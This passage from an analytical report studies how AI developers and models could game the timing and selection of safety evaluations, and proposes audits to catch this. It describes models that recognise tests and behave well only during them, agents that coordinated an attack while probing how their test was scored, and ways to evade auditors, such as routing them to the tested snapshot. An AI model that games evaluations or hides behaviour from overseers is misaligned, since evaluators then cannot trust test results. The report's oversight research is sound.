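A supervisor without daily data can still learn a lot from how long each deal has left to run. A former Lehman executive told Valukas that the bank sold assets four or five days before a quarter closed and bought them back four or five days after the next one began. If Lehman had published its repurchase commitments for 30 May 2008, sorted by due date, readers would have seen that about $50 billion of securities was coming back, most of it within ten days. They could have added that amount to the reported balance sheet.

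An unusual number of repos that start just before the reporting date and end just after it is a warning sign. Short terms alone are not suspicious, because many ordinary repos last a single night, and a bank that makes the same amount of seven-day repos every day will always have some that span the reporting date. Suppose a bank normally has $10 billion of seven-day repos outstanding but has $30 billion on 30 June. If it doesn't renew the extra $20 billion in July, it probably made those repos because of the reporting date.

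This check works only if a contract commits the bank to reverse the deal. Munyan found no sign that the foreign dealers in his study had promised to buy back the securities they sold, though they tended to do so. Their end-of-quarter accounts would have contained no such commitment, and only the daily balances could show the pattern.

A bank that stops lending, like the one in the first example, also leaves no contract open on the reporting date, so the evidence is in the loans that ended shortly before. If the bank usually lends for a week but offers only three days on 26 June, the loan ends before the quarter does. One such loan means little, but if the bank shortened many loans this way every quarter, that would be good evidence that it was planning around the date.

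### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The banking evidence shows that many regulated companies changed their behavior around a known date when doing so was cheap, temporary and rewarded. This makes it more plausible that AI developers would time their safety tests, but it can't show how often they do. The methods that detected the banks' behavior also depend on conditions that AI safety mostly lacks.

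A bank can calculate its total assets every evening under published accounting rules. Repo 105 exploited a gap in those rules, but they still provided a common measure. Model safety has no such measure, and results vary with the test. A large developer could afford to run an automated refusal test with 2,000 prompts a day, which would require 180,000 answers over a 90-day quarter. Expert assessments that take weeks could not be used to produce a daily average.

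A developer can also have one candidate model tested and release another. A bank that shrinks for a reporting date wants its profitable business back afterwards, and the rebound in early July is an important part of the evidence against it. A developer that switches models has no need to switch back, so measurements of the tested candidate could stay steady for months without revealing the switch.

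Replacing a model also makes an average less informative. Suppose Heron complies with 1% of dangerous requests for 80 days, and the developer then replaces it with a version that complies with 5%. The 90-day average is 1.44%, which is accurate for the period but far too low for the model people are now using.

Munyan had data from 24 quarter-ends, all fixed by the calendar, and a comparison group of American banks that reported averages. A developer may release only a few major models a year and usually chooses the test dates itself. Without a comparison group that reports averages, an outsider who sees good results on a few of those dates can't tell whether the developer chose them to get good results.

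## Predictable and surprise inspections

Banks know every quarter-end date years in advance. Inspectors can remove that advantage by arriving unannounced, as American restaurant inspectors do, but many inspections follow a schedule. US aviation rules, for example, call for one set of aircraft checks every 400 to 600 flight hours. Economists have studied when each approach works better. Two American pollution studies show how inspected parties behave when they can predict or choose the date.

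### One bad week in thirteen

Suppose again that Heron has one bad week in a thirteen-week quarter, and that any test in that week would reveal the problem. If the developer knows the test date and can choose when the bad week falls, the test will miss it. Testing in four different weeks of the quarter, chosen at random, catches it with probability 4/13, or about 31%. If every quarter has one bad week, testing this way for a year catches at least one with probability 1 − (9/13)⁴, or about 77%.

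Keeping test dates secret doesn't improve detection when the developer can't control when the bad week falls. An accidental faulty update is as likely to fall in a week with an announced test as in one with a surprise test, so four announced tests would also catch it 31% of the time.

Keeping test dates secret helps most against a developer that takes care only when it expects a test. Suppose Heron's developer keeps its filter strict for four weeks of a 13-week quarter and loose for the other nine. If it knows which four weeks will be tested, it can be strict in those weeks, and the tests will miss the loose ones. If the tester secretly picks four weeks at random, the chance that all four are strict weeks is 1 in 715.

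If the tester always runs four tests a quarter, the developer knows after the fourth that no more will come that quarter. The tester can avoid this by giving each week an independent 4/13 chance of a test. The number of tests then varies, and about one quarter in 120 has none.

### When an announced test deters more

Random tests can also change how the developer behaves, if they are frequent enough. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, uses police and speeding drivers to examine when a school should tell students what will be on a test. In the basic model, an inspection reveals only what someone is doing at that moment. A person who knows the odds behaves well if

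p × F > b

where p is the chance of an inspection, F is the penalty and b is the gain from misbehaving.

Suppose Heron's developer gains 1 unit for each week it runs a loose filter and loses 5 units if it fails a test. The developer will keep the filter strict in any week when the chance of a test is above 20%.

| Testing plan | Chance of a test | Weeks with a strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One test in an announced week | 100% in that week, 0% in the others | 1 |
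| One test on average, in any week | 8% each week | 0 |
| One test on average, within four announced weeks | 25% in each of the four | 4 |
| Four tests on average, in any week | 31% each week | 13 |

Keeping test dates secret encourages the developer to behave well all quarter if there are enough tests. If there is only one, the chance of a test in any given week is too low to influence the developer, and announcing the date at least ensures good behaviour that week. Lazear's conclusion therefore depends on how expensive monitoring is and how hard it is to behave well. Students who find learning very hard need concentrated incentives, so the school should tell them exactly what the test requires.

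The third plan in the table combines the two approaches by announcing the period but not the date. In a related result, *A Rational Theory of Random Crackdowns* (Eeckhout, Persico and Todd, 2005) shows that occasional periods of especially intense surveillance can be part of the best strategy for police who want to minimise crime.

### Inspecting to deter and inspecting to learn

Lazear's model leaves out the value of what an inspector learns, which Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz (2020) include in *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews*. In their model, a firm's quality is either high or low and changes at random, but effort makes high quality more likely. The public can't see the quality or the effort, so the firm's income depends on its reputation. Each inspection reveals the firm's quality to everyone, and the regulator commits to its inspection plan in advance.

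The firm makes full effort if, at every moment,

average of e^(−(r + λ)T) ≥ q

Here T is the time until the next inspection, r is the rate at which the firm discounts future income, and λ is the rate at which quality changes. The right-hand side, q, is the cost of effort as a share of what effort would earn if an inspection followed immediately. A distant inspection motivates the firm less because the reward comes later and the benefit of today's effort may have worn off by then.

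When inspection dates are announced, the firm's incentive to work is weakest just after an inspection. The regulator has to schedule the next one early enough to keep the firm working even then, which makes the incentive stronger than necessary for the rest of the interval. If the chance of an inspection is the same every day, the incentive stays constant. Suppose r + λ is 1 per year and q is one half. Announced inspections must then come every 0.69 years, or 1.44 times a year, whereas random inspections on secret dates need to come only once a year on average, which is about 30% less often.

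Random dates are less useful for learning about quality. Some inspections will come soon after the last one, when quality has probably not changed, and others will come late. If a regulator mainly wants information, for instance to help students choose between schools, it does better to inspect at fixed intervals, each long enough for its knowledge to go out of date. Varas and colleagues therefore find that fixed dates are best when information matters most, and random dates are best when incentives do.

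When both matter, the best plan can combine them. Each firm gets a guaranteed pause after an inspection. When the pause ends, the regulator inspects some firms immediately and puts the rest in a pool, where each faces a constant chance of inspection. With the same numbers and a three-month pause, the regulator would inspect 28% of firms at three months and put 72% in the pool, where they would wait another year on average. This takes about 1.04 inspections per firm per year, so the pause adds few inspections.

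### Evidence, accidents and commitment

Surprise inspections have less of an advantage if lapses leave evidence. Suppose any lapse leaves a permanent trace that the next inspection always finds. Knowing the date doesn't help the firm, because it can't undo past lapses. In the simplest version of this case, fixed and random dates deter equally well for the same cost.

Whether fixed or random inspection dates work better can also depend on whether a lapse prolongs or shortens the work. A founder who diverts investors' money delays the product, so the project and its funding last longer. He expects to still be there for an inspection a year away, so a fixed date deters him. A bank that neglects its risks may collapse within the year, so its managers have less reason to worry about a distant inspection. Random dates suit this case better because the managers always face some chance of an early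 inspection.

When an inspection can miss a lapse, a second visit soon after a pass will probably miss it too, which is another reason to space visits out. With such inspections, random dates are better only when neglect makes an accident much more likely.

Random inspections also depend on the inspector carrying them out as promised. If it expects everyone to comply, it can save money by skipping today's visit. Outsiders would notice a missed annual inspection, but not a missed random one. Varas and colleagues suggest that an inspector with many firms could commit to visiting a certain fraction of them in each period. *Relational enforcement* (Wagner and Knoepfle, 2021) studies an arrangement in which the inspected party is also expected to report its own lapses. In this arrangement, the inspector gets maximum compliance from predictable inspection cycles, which it suspends while the inspected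 party reports non-compliance.

### Cleaner air every sixth day

Researchers can rarely observe what inspected parties do between inspections. *Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) describes a case where satellites could. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) requires counties to keep fine particles in the air below national limits. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites sample only every sixth day, which costs about $21,000 a year per site, compared with $41,000 for daily sampling. The EPA publishes the sampling dates before the year begins.

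Zou used satellite measurements from 2001 to 2013 to compare the air around these sites on monitored and unmonitored days. Particle pollution was 1.6% lower on monitored days, about the same as the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and traffic don't follow a six-day cycle, so the schedule is the likely cause. The gap also disappeared after a monitor was retired, and there was none around sites that sampled every day, which supports this explanation.

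The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the limit, and was almost zero when the same county had recently had clean air. A 7% gap could change whether a county passes. One of the limits was a three-year average of 15 micrograms per cubic metre. If a site averaged 14.5 on its monitored days, and the air on those days was 7% cleaner than on the other five, the true average would be about 15.4, and the county would pass although its air was over the limit. This assumes that the gap lasts all three years, whereas Zou found large gaps mainly at critical times.

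Local governments probably contributed to this. Across 346 cities and metropolitan areas, officials were 10% more likely to issue a public air quality warning on a monitored day. These warnings ask residents to reduce pollution, for example by driving less. Large gaps were also more common in areas with many makers of wood products. This polluting industry often runs below full capacity, which may make it easier for its plants to cut back for a day.

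The satellite passes once a day, at about 10:30 a.m., and measures the whole column of air, while the monitors sample at ground level, usually for 24 hours. The 1.6% figure is therefore an imprecise measure of the error in the official readings, but it is good evidence that people adjusted to the schedule.

### Choosing when not to measure

An inspected party that runs its own monitor can also skip a measurement. In September 2013, lane closures at the George Washington Bridge caused five days of traffic jams in Fort Lee, New Jersey. A pollution monitor in nearby Jersey City was out of operation for 13 days around that time, its longest gap in about a decade. The EPA blamed an equipment malfunction.

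Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked more widely at whether readings go missing when officials expect bad air. American states run their own monitors, and each monitor can typically miss up to 25% of its scheduled readings in a quarter. Many local governments issue public alerts when they forecast high pollution, so an alert shows that officials expected bad air before the monitor recorded it. The Jersey City monitor's rate of successful readings was normally 88%, but it was 28 percentage points lower on the day of an alert, across 21 alerts from 2007 to 2014.

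The researchers then ran the same test on 1,359 monitors. Chance alone would make about 68 of them look significant at the 5% level, so the researchers corrected for the number of monitors tested. To see how often chance could explain a monitor's missing readings, they moved its alerts to random dates and repeated the calculation many times. Suspicious monitors clustered in 14 metropolitan areas, although the test did not use location, and they were more common in counties that were already breaking the pollution limits.

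EPA officials suggested an innocent explanation: local agencies may take monitors offline for maintenance to prepare for a pollution episode. This could explain a gap just before an alert better than one on the day of the alert. But maintenance can't be ruled out for any single monitor, and Mu and colleagues present their list as a guide to where regulators should look.

Schools can influence test results by changing who takes the test. Figlio (2005), in *Testing, Crime and Punishment*, examined 41,803 incidents in which a school suspended two students. Schools generally punished low-scoring students more harshly than high-scoring ones, and the difference grew substantially during the testing period. It grew only in the grades that took the tests, so a general change in discipline at that time of year can't explain it. Heron's developer similarly selected what was tested by sending only its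 safest candidate to outside testers.

### Better conduct and better records

These studies show that behaviour changed around a measurement, not that anyone lied. Zou found that the air really was cleaner on monitored days, and that the gap came from cutting pollution on those days, not from moving it to other days. The monitors' readings were accurate for those days but misleading as a sample of the whole year.

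If an AI developer put extra staff on reviewing dangerous requests during a test week, users would be safer that week. The developer might sincerely see the test as a reason to take more care, but a reader who took the result as typical would still be misled. Switching off an air pollution monitor before a traffic jam is different, because it improves the record without making the air cleaner.

Officials who issue a warning on a monitored day may want to protect the public, pass the test or both. Zou's comparison shows that the schedule influenced them on average, but it can't show what motivated a warning on a particular day.

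### Random tasks in repeated AI tests

Most work on strategic behaviour in AI evaluation deals with the content of tests rather than their timing. *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues) models an evaluator that knows only some of the tasks that matter to society and a developer that may know others. The developer trains its AI model to maximise its expected score. If the evaluator publishes a fixed list of tasks, the developer has no reason to work on anything else.

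If the evaluator instead draws a task at random from a private list, the developer has to prepare for everything it thinks might be on that list. This can include tasks the evaluator has never heard of, if the developer thinks the evaluator might know about them. The evaluator benefits most when the developer is well informed and assumes the evaluator is too. A developer that correctly guesses that the list is narrow will prepare only for that list.

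A score from a single task is very noisy, so evaluators will want to use more tasks. But in the model each round reveals the tasks it used, and the developer gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test. Truong and colleagues show that, if the evaluator never corrects its list, the resulting loss to society is at most a share

m / (m + N)

of its maximum, where m is the number of tasks revealed so far and N is the number of all relevant tasks. With 400 relevant tasks, ten rounds of 4 tasks give a limit of 9%, and ten rounds of 32 give 44%. These are upper limits, so the actual loss may be much smaller, and the formula assumes that the developer's beliefs were accurate at the start.

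The evaluator can counter this by finding and filling gaps in its list. In a simulation based on 48 AI models' results on MMLU-Pro, a general knowledge benchmark, the loss kept growing if the evaluator never updated its list, but rose and then fell if it did. The worst combination was revealing many tasks and updating slowly, which Truong and colleagues say is how many benchmarks work by default. Updates are slow in practice. HELM, a public collection of benchmarks, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years. Private tests are also harder for the public to check.

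The model assumes that a developer that trains for a task really does get better at it, so it doesn't cover window-dressing, such as tightening a filter for a week. Random tasks make it harder to prepare for the content of a test, but a developer that knows the date can still make its AI model refuse more requests of every kind during the week of the test.

### How far the models fit AI developers

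All these inspection models assume that the inspector can choose the date. This is realistic for a released AI model, which a tester can query through an ordinary customer account, but usually not before release, when outside testers have to ask the developer for access. Proposals for unannounced AI reviews would need to give testers standing access, because a request for access would alert the developer.

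The penalty also has to be large enough. Under Lazear's condition, even a test that is certain to happen won't deter Heron's developer from using a loose filter if failing hurts the developer less than the loose filter benefits it. When testing is voluntary and the developer can release the model anyway, a bad result may mainly hurt its reputation. The model of Varas and colleagues fits that situation fairly well, but only if someone publishes the result.

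How often surprise tests are needed depends on how fast the system can change. In the numerical example, one random inspection a year was enough because the benefit of effort lasted about a year. If it lasted about a week and q were still one half, the regulator would need about 52 inspections a year. Changing a model's weights takes further training, but a developer can change a filter or an instruction very quickly. Occasional expert assessments therefore can't police filter settings, even if their dates are secret. Frequent automated tests might, and so might a complete log of changes, which would make past lapses visible and reduce the need for surprise.

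Varas and colleagues also assume that an inspection reveals true quality. AI tests often do not, especially if the model recognises them. In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, an evaluator thinks a model is equally likely to be safe or to sabotage 1% of its coding tasks. If the model passes 1,000 tests, the odds that it is a saboteur fall below 1 in 20,000. But that calculation assumes that a saboteur behaves the same way in tests and in real use. If it recognises every test and behaves well in all of them, the 1,000 passes provide no evidence, and the odds stay even.

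The distinction between deterring and learning carries over more easily. Measuring a dangerous ability is mainly a way to learn, so a scheduled assessment suits it, as long as the developer has little reason or opportunity to hide the ability. Developers can more easily tighten safeguards for a week and then loosen them, so random checks are more useful for safeguards. A developer might also want a dangerous ability to go unnoticed, for example if a high score would delay a release, and could then game a scheduled assessment too.

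## Auditing the timing of AI safety evaluations

Embedded assessments would reduce a developer's control over when outsiders examine its unreleased models. In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators work inside the company, usually in its offices, with access to its systems, staff and documents similar to an employee's. Charnock and colleagues compare four ways to time such visits and recommend a fifth arrangement, in which the evaluators stay permanently.

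### Who picks the date

An ad hoc review happens when the developer and the evaluator agree to it. Nothing commits the developer to a review, so in practice it controls the date. It can wait until it has fixed a fault, or never ask for a review. Charnock and colleagues warn that this freedom can bias the results towards good findings. Suppose Heron's safeguards are sound in half of all quarters, and the developer's internal tests judge them correctly 80% of the time. If the developer invites evaluators only after good internal results, the evaluators will find sound safeguards in 80% of the quarters they review, even if they make no mistakes. Ad hoc reviews are the easiest to arrange, so they are useful for trying out a method, but each one may need a new agreement.

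A periodic review follows a fixed schedule, such as every three months, so the developer can't skip a bad quarter. The developer can still prepare for it, for example by tidying its documents or influencing how staff behave. It could also start using a new model internally the day after the evaluators leave, and that model could then run for almost three months before anyone outside examined it. Each review takes staff time on both sides, although they can reuse the same security arrangements. Repeating the same tests shows whether earlier faults have come back.

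Evaluators can also examine several developers over the same period. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the risk from AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI during those two months. A shared period makes it harder for any one company to pick the month that suits it best. But a company that knows the dates in advance could keep a troubling model out of internal use until the period ends.

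Event-based reviews follow a trigger, an event that both sides agreed in advance would call for a new evaluation. Charnock and colleagues suggest using large gains in ability, new tools or a larger computing budget, changes to monitoring, serious incidents, and signs that a safeguard has failed as triggers. Often only the developer can see that a trigger has occurred, so it still has some control over the date. It could report the event late or divide a large change into small ones. If a gain of 10 points on a hacking test between versions triggers a review, three updates that each add 6 points would raise the score by 18 without triggering one. Measuring every gain from the last version reviewed would prevent this.

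Event-based reviews use scarce evaluators when the risk has changed, but nobody can plan for them. A review that follows an incident comes after the harm and can also take a long time. According to The Decoder, METR has acknowledged that fully investigating an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months.

In an unannounced review, the developer knows the period in which evaluators may arrive, but the evaluators choose the day. Inspectors of nuclear sites, drug factories and British restaurants work this way. This approach gives the developer the least chance to prepare, provided that both sides arrange any vetting, company laptops and escorts beforehand. But a surprise visit may force a developer to pause or change a large training run. Charnock and colleagues expect surprise to add little when the thing under review, such as a model's weights, is hard to alter quickly.

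In a continuous assessment, the evaluators are always present and decide each day what to examine, which largely removes the developer's choice of date. Other American industries already have resident inspectors. Slaughterhouses may not operate without a federal inspector present, each nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors, and bank examiners work permanently at banks with more than $500 billion in assets. A developer could still try to hide something, for example by limiting which models the evaluators may see or by moving sensitive discussions to channels they can't read. Continuous assessment also costs the most, because both sides need staff for it all year.

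The length of a review can matter as much as its starting date. If it ends on a fixed day, a developer could use up the time by answering questions slowly. Where continuous access isn't yet possible, Charnock and colleagues therefore prefer reviews that last until the evaluators have completed an agreed set of tests. They would hold these reviews periodically and add more after trigger events.

### Two pilots in 2026

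METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment of this kind in March 2026. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic testing part of the system that monitors the company's own AI agents. The employee found several weaknesses that Anthropic hadn't known about, and Anthropic fixed one within 24 hours of learning about it. The review was ad hoc, and there was only a tentative plan for a second.

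The second pilot followed the break-in at Hugging Face. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, went to OpenAI to find out how its agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a visit planned for two days at the end of July, which grew to six days after OpenAI invited the team back twice in August. The team concluded that hundreds of agents had coordinated the attack, and that they seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test they were taking would be scored.

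The extra days improved the evidence. After the first visit, the team had questions about how OpenAI had put together the data it supplied. After the second, the team reported that the data were incomplete, and OpenAI provided a fuller set. If the review had ended on the planned date, the team would have had to base its conclusions on the weaker data. OpenAI's offer to extend the visit counts in its favour, but the team had no right to an extension.

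OpenAI also chose the period under investigation, 26 June to 13 July. The scope excluded earlier incidents during training, so the team could not determine whether there had been warnings that OpenAI should have acted on. The team also could not query the model involved.

The team had about 1,300 very long transcripts to analyse and gave much of that work to AI agents, which it described as often unreliable. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it used free credits for running AI models, which it estimates were worth about $400,000. Few evaluators could pay that much themselves, so a developer can influence which investigations take place by choosing which ones receive credits.

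METR and Redwood Research have since run a similar exercise at OpenAI to the one METR ran at Anthropic. One employee from each organisation spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses, according to an account published on 22 October 2026. Evaluators found unknown faults at both companies within three weeks, which suggests that many developers' systems would have some and that a developer can't reliably predict a good result. This makes it harder to game such a review by choosing its date.

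### What became of the September commitments

In September 2026, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give independent evaluators access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei of Anthropic described this access as ongoing.

Anthropic began first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had started work. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company computers, desks and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators have fewer privileges. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, is in the lowest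 of three tiers, where evaluators need Anthropic's approval to publish.

These terms were the result of bargaining. Days earlier, Reuters had reported that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with four evaluators.

| Evaluator at OpenAI | Agreed period or scope | Subject |
| --- | --- | --- |
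| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, in training, tests and internal use |
| Transluce | Six weeks | OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| METR | OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Misaligned behaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed |
| Goodfire | Continuing collaboration | The internal workings of models during training |

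The periods for Apollo Research and Transluce come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Both periods are fixed, so neither arrangement is continuous.

Critics said that OpenAI had promised more. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo Research may interview, and that Transluce can see only the models and documents OpenAI has approved. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, points out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen the relationships,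 and that evaluators can ask to speak to staff outside the approved list. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet the September promise.

OpenAI's terms are better for an audit of timing than this criticism suggests. As quoted by Mowshowitz, the terms let METR sample checkpoints from the training run and set its own priorities within it. OpenAI chose the run, but it is the largest one so far, so the choice follows a rule outsiders can understand. Apollo Research will get records of the developers' interventions during training, which it had asked for in its proposal for training-run assessments. The weak point is that OpenAI will give Apollo "selected" models and checkpoints, which leaves open who selects them.

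### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

Even a good audit of the test date is of little use if customers get a different model from the one tested. Evaluators with enough access can look up which version is running, but outsiders have to work it out from the model's answers.

Auditors can use a statistical comparison to check whether the public service runs the same model as the tested snapshot. Gao, Liang and Guestrin call this approach model equality testing, and Cai and colleagues have studied how to detect model substitution, in which a provider serves a different model from the one it names. In a simple version, an auditor sends the same prompts to the snapshot and the public service many times and measures how much the two sets of answers differ. The auditor then pools the answers, splits them at random into two new sets, and measures the difference again, repeating the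 split thousands of times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the auditor concludes that the systems are different. Two identical systems will fail this test 5% of the time.

The number of answers needed depends on the size of the difference. Suppose the tested version of Heron complies with 1% of dangerous requests, and the auditor compares only the compliance rates. To have a 90% chance of noticing a change, with a 5% chance of a false alarm, the auditor needs roughly these numbers:

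| What the public service does | Answers needed from each system |
| --- | --- |
| Complies with 4% of dangerous requests | 560 |
| Complies with 2% | 3,100 |
| Sends one request in five to a version that complies with 4%, and the rest to the tested version | 7,500 |

An automated test could do any of these, but repeating it makes false alarms more likely. An auditor who checks an unchanged system every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.1% per check reduces that chance to about 5%, but each check then needs more answers.

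A comparison can also miss a change. If the prompts are harmless, loosening a filter won't change the answers. A developer that recognises the auditor's account could route it to the tested snapshot and everyone else to another version, so the auditor should use ordinary accounts. The test also needs the old snapshot, or at least a stored set of its answers. A positive result shows only that something changed, possibly because of an update the developer had announced.

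A cryptographic fingerprint is more exact. With little computation, a standard program turns the file of weights into a short code. Changing a single number in the file changes the code, and the chance that two different files share a code is negligible. A developer could publish the code in the system card without revealing anything useful about the weights, and an auditor inside the company could later check whether the file in use produces the same code.

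The fingerprint can be too strict, because developers often store weights with fewer digits to make a model cheaper to run, which changes the fingerprint completely even if the behaviour hardly changes. Heron's developer could also loosen the filter without changing the weights' fingerprint, so the fingerprint should cover the instructions, tools and filter settings too. Someone also has to check the machines, because the fingerprint alone doesn't show which file is being used to answer customers' requests.

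Secure hardware can provide that link. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area and issue a signed statement of what they loaded, including the fingerprint of the weights. An auditor or a customer can check the signature. This check has no sampling error, and deceiving it would require breaking the hardware or stealing its keys. The developer has to adapt its systems to run this way, which may slow them down. The statements cover only the machines that issue them, so they would miss a filter running on a machine that issues none.

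These checks are easiest if the developer prepares for them before the test by saving the snapshot and recording its fingerprint. They would have been little help in investigating the Hugging Face incident, because the team had transcripts but couldn't query the model.

### A timing audit of one release

The following audit of Heron combines several proposals: Apollo Research's log of interventions, the Frontier Model Forum's advice on preregistration, the spot checks and checkpoint reviews in Charnock and colleagues, and banking regulators' comparison of reporting-date figures with averages. It does not describe an existing practice.

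Before training starts in January, Heron's developer opens a log of every checkpoint it saves, including those on abandoned branches, and every safety test it starts, including those it stops early. Each entry gives the date, the checkpoint's fingerprint, the settings and the result. Once a week, the developer sends the auditor a fingerprint of the whole log. If anyone later changes an old entry, the log will no longer match the fingerprint the auditor holds. Current advice on reporting is less demanding. In its playbook for outside evaluations, OpenAI asks that reports name the model, its reasoning setting, tools and safeguards, but the list doesn't include the checkpoint or the date of the test.

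The developer and the auditor also agree in advance which results the system card must contain. For Heron, the card must cover the checkpoints a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through post-training, the final checkpoint, and the released snapshot if it differs from the final checkpoint. When the developer repeats a test, the card must give every result. The developer may leave out a run only if it can document a bug, the same standard that American drug makers must meet. It can add tests later, but the card must label them as additions so that readers know the developer could have chosen them after seeing earlier results.

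When post-training ends, the auditor draws extra checkpoints at random and tests them. Suppose the developer saved 60 checkpoints, and 6 of them deceive users. A later fix hid the deception, but testing any of those 6 would reveal it. Testing 10 random checkpoints gives a 68% chance of finding at least one of the 6, and testing 20 raises this to 92%. The developer must keep all 60 until the draw, and the draw should use numbers that neither side controls, such as the results of a public lottery.

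The auditor draws dates in the same way. Suppose Heron's filter was strict for 20 days around the test and loose for the other 80 days of the period. The auditor picks two days at random and rebuilds the system for each from the settings in the log. Both days would fall in the strict period only about 4% of the time, so even two dates would probably expose the change. The auditor then publishes the average failure rate for the random dates beside the rate on the test date. As with banks, a gap at every release would be stronger evidence than a gap at just one.

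Finally, the auditor reconciles the tests in the log with the tests in the card.

| Heron's safety test runs | Number |
| --- | --- |
| Published in the system card | 31 |
| Stopped or discarded because of a documented bug | 6 |
| Run on candidates the developer dropped | 7 |
| Missing from the card without explanation | 2 |
| Total in the log | 46 |

The two unexplained runs may be a clerical error, so the auditor checks their results before drawing a conclusion. If both were worse than the published results, that would be evidence of selective reporting. The seven runs on dropped candidates are legitimate, but the auditor needs their scores to estimate how much of the winning candidate's score was due to luck.

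A developer could still leave a test out of the log. To check for this, the auditor takes a random sample of safety tests from the developer's computing records and looks for each one in the log. If a tenth of all tests were missing from the log, a sample of 30 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them. This works only if the computing records are complete and the auditor can recognise a safety test in them.

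A large developer could afford the automated part of this audit, since testing 20 extra checkpoints on 2,000 prompts each takes only 40,000 answers. Expert assessments are too slow to repeat on every checkpoint, so the auditor would have to reserve them for the released snapshot and perhaps one other. The audit would therefore be much better at detecting a change in refusals than a change in how well the model can help an expert attacker.

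The audit would still leave the developer's motives open, and it can't correct for a model that behaves well because it recognises a test.

### The objections

Developers have to vet evaluators, provide computers and supervised rooms, and have staff answer the evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues reply that most of this resembles hiring a new employee, and that incidents are expensive too. They quote OpenAI's statement that the Hugging Face incident brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Comparing the two expenses is only partly fair, since nobody knows whether an earlier assessment would have prevented the incident. But the three-week exercises needed only one or two people to find new weaknesses, which is a small expense for companies of this size.

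Secrecy is a more serious difficulty. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its keys for using public models and had later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. A developer could reasonably hesitate to send unreleased checkpoints to an outside organisation after that. The risk of theft is lower if evaluators work on the developer's premises and computers, which favours embedded assessment over remote testing. Embedded assessment doesn't settle what evaluators may publish, because the information a company most wants to protect can also be relevant to the risk its models pose, as a person familiar with past dealings told Reuters.

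Much of a timing audit relies on dates, fingerprints and the number of tests, which reveal little about how a model works. But the log of interventions records how the developer trains its models, so the auditor would have to read it on site and publish only a summary.

Apollo Research's agreement shows how confidentiality can weaken a finding. According to the terms quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or it can be established independently by Apollo Research. If an employee told an evaluator that a release team had picked a test date because the filter would be strict that week, the evaluator might be unable to report it. However, Apollo Research is allowed to say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions. It also has the right to publicly describe the conditions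 of its work.

There are also very few qualified evaluators, and the same ones appear repeatedly. METR has six people at Anthropic while also preparing assessments at OpenAI. Skilled people may be harder to find than money, since METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Charnock and colleagues expect embedded work to draw some of these people away from testing models before release. A timing audit could take up less of their time if an ordinary auditing firm compared the log with the system card, which requires care more than knowledge of AI, and left specialists to choose and interpret the tests.

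Evaluators who stay for years may grow close to the people they assess or hope to work for them. Other industries limit this by rotating inspectors and by making them wait before taking a job with a company they have inspected. Some American bank examiners, for example, must wait one year. However, rotation requires each new evaluator to learn the developer's systems again. Charnock and colleagues suggest a less burdensome safeguard: regular reviews of the findings by the evaluators' colleagues who don't work at the developer.

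Short visits don't avoid the problem. In its account of six days at OpenAI, METR says it knew its investigation might discourage developers from inviting outsiders after future incidents. It says this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although it stands by its conclusions. That pressure came from needing another invitation, so a resident evaluator with guaranteed access would feel it less. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose which evaluators to let in, which creates a similar pressure. Goodfire's position at OpenAI is the least independent of the four. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion.

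Long residence therefore threatens evaluators' independence mainly when the developer can end it at will. If the agreement guaranteed access for a fixed number of years, regardless of their findings, resident evaluators would have less reason to soften a finding than visiting evaluators who hope to be invited back.

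## Timing and disclosure rules in law and company policy

The embedded assessments at Anthropic and OpenAI depend on private agreements. Laws and company policies also contain rules on when developers must test their models and what they must report, but most of these rules let the developer choose the date.

### The EU's Code of Practice

The most detailed rules are in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Its Safety and Security chapter describes one way for developers of the most capable models to meet their duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but developers that don't sign must comply with the Act in another way. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement to begin a year later, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks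 from AI.

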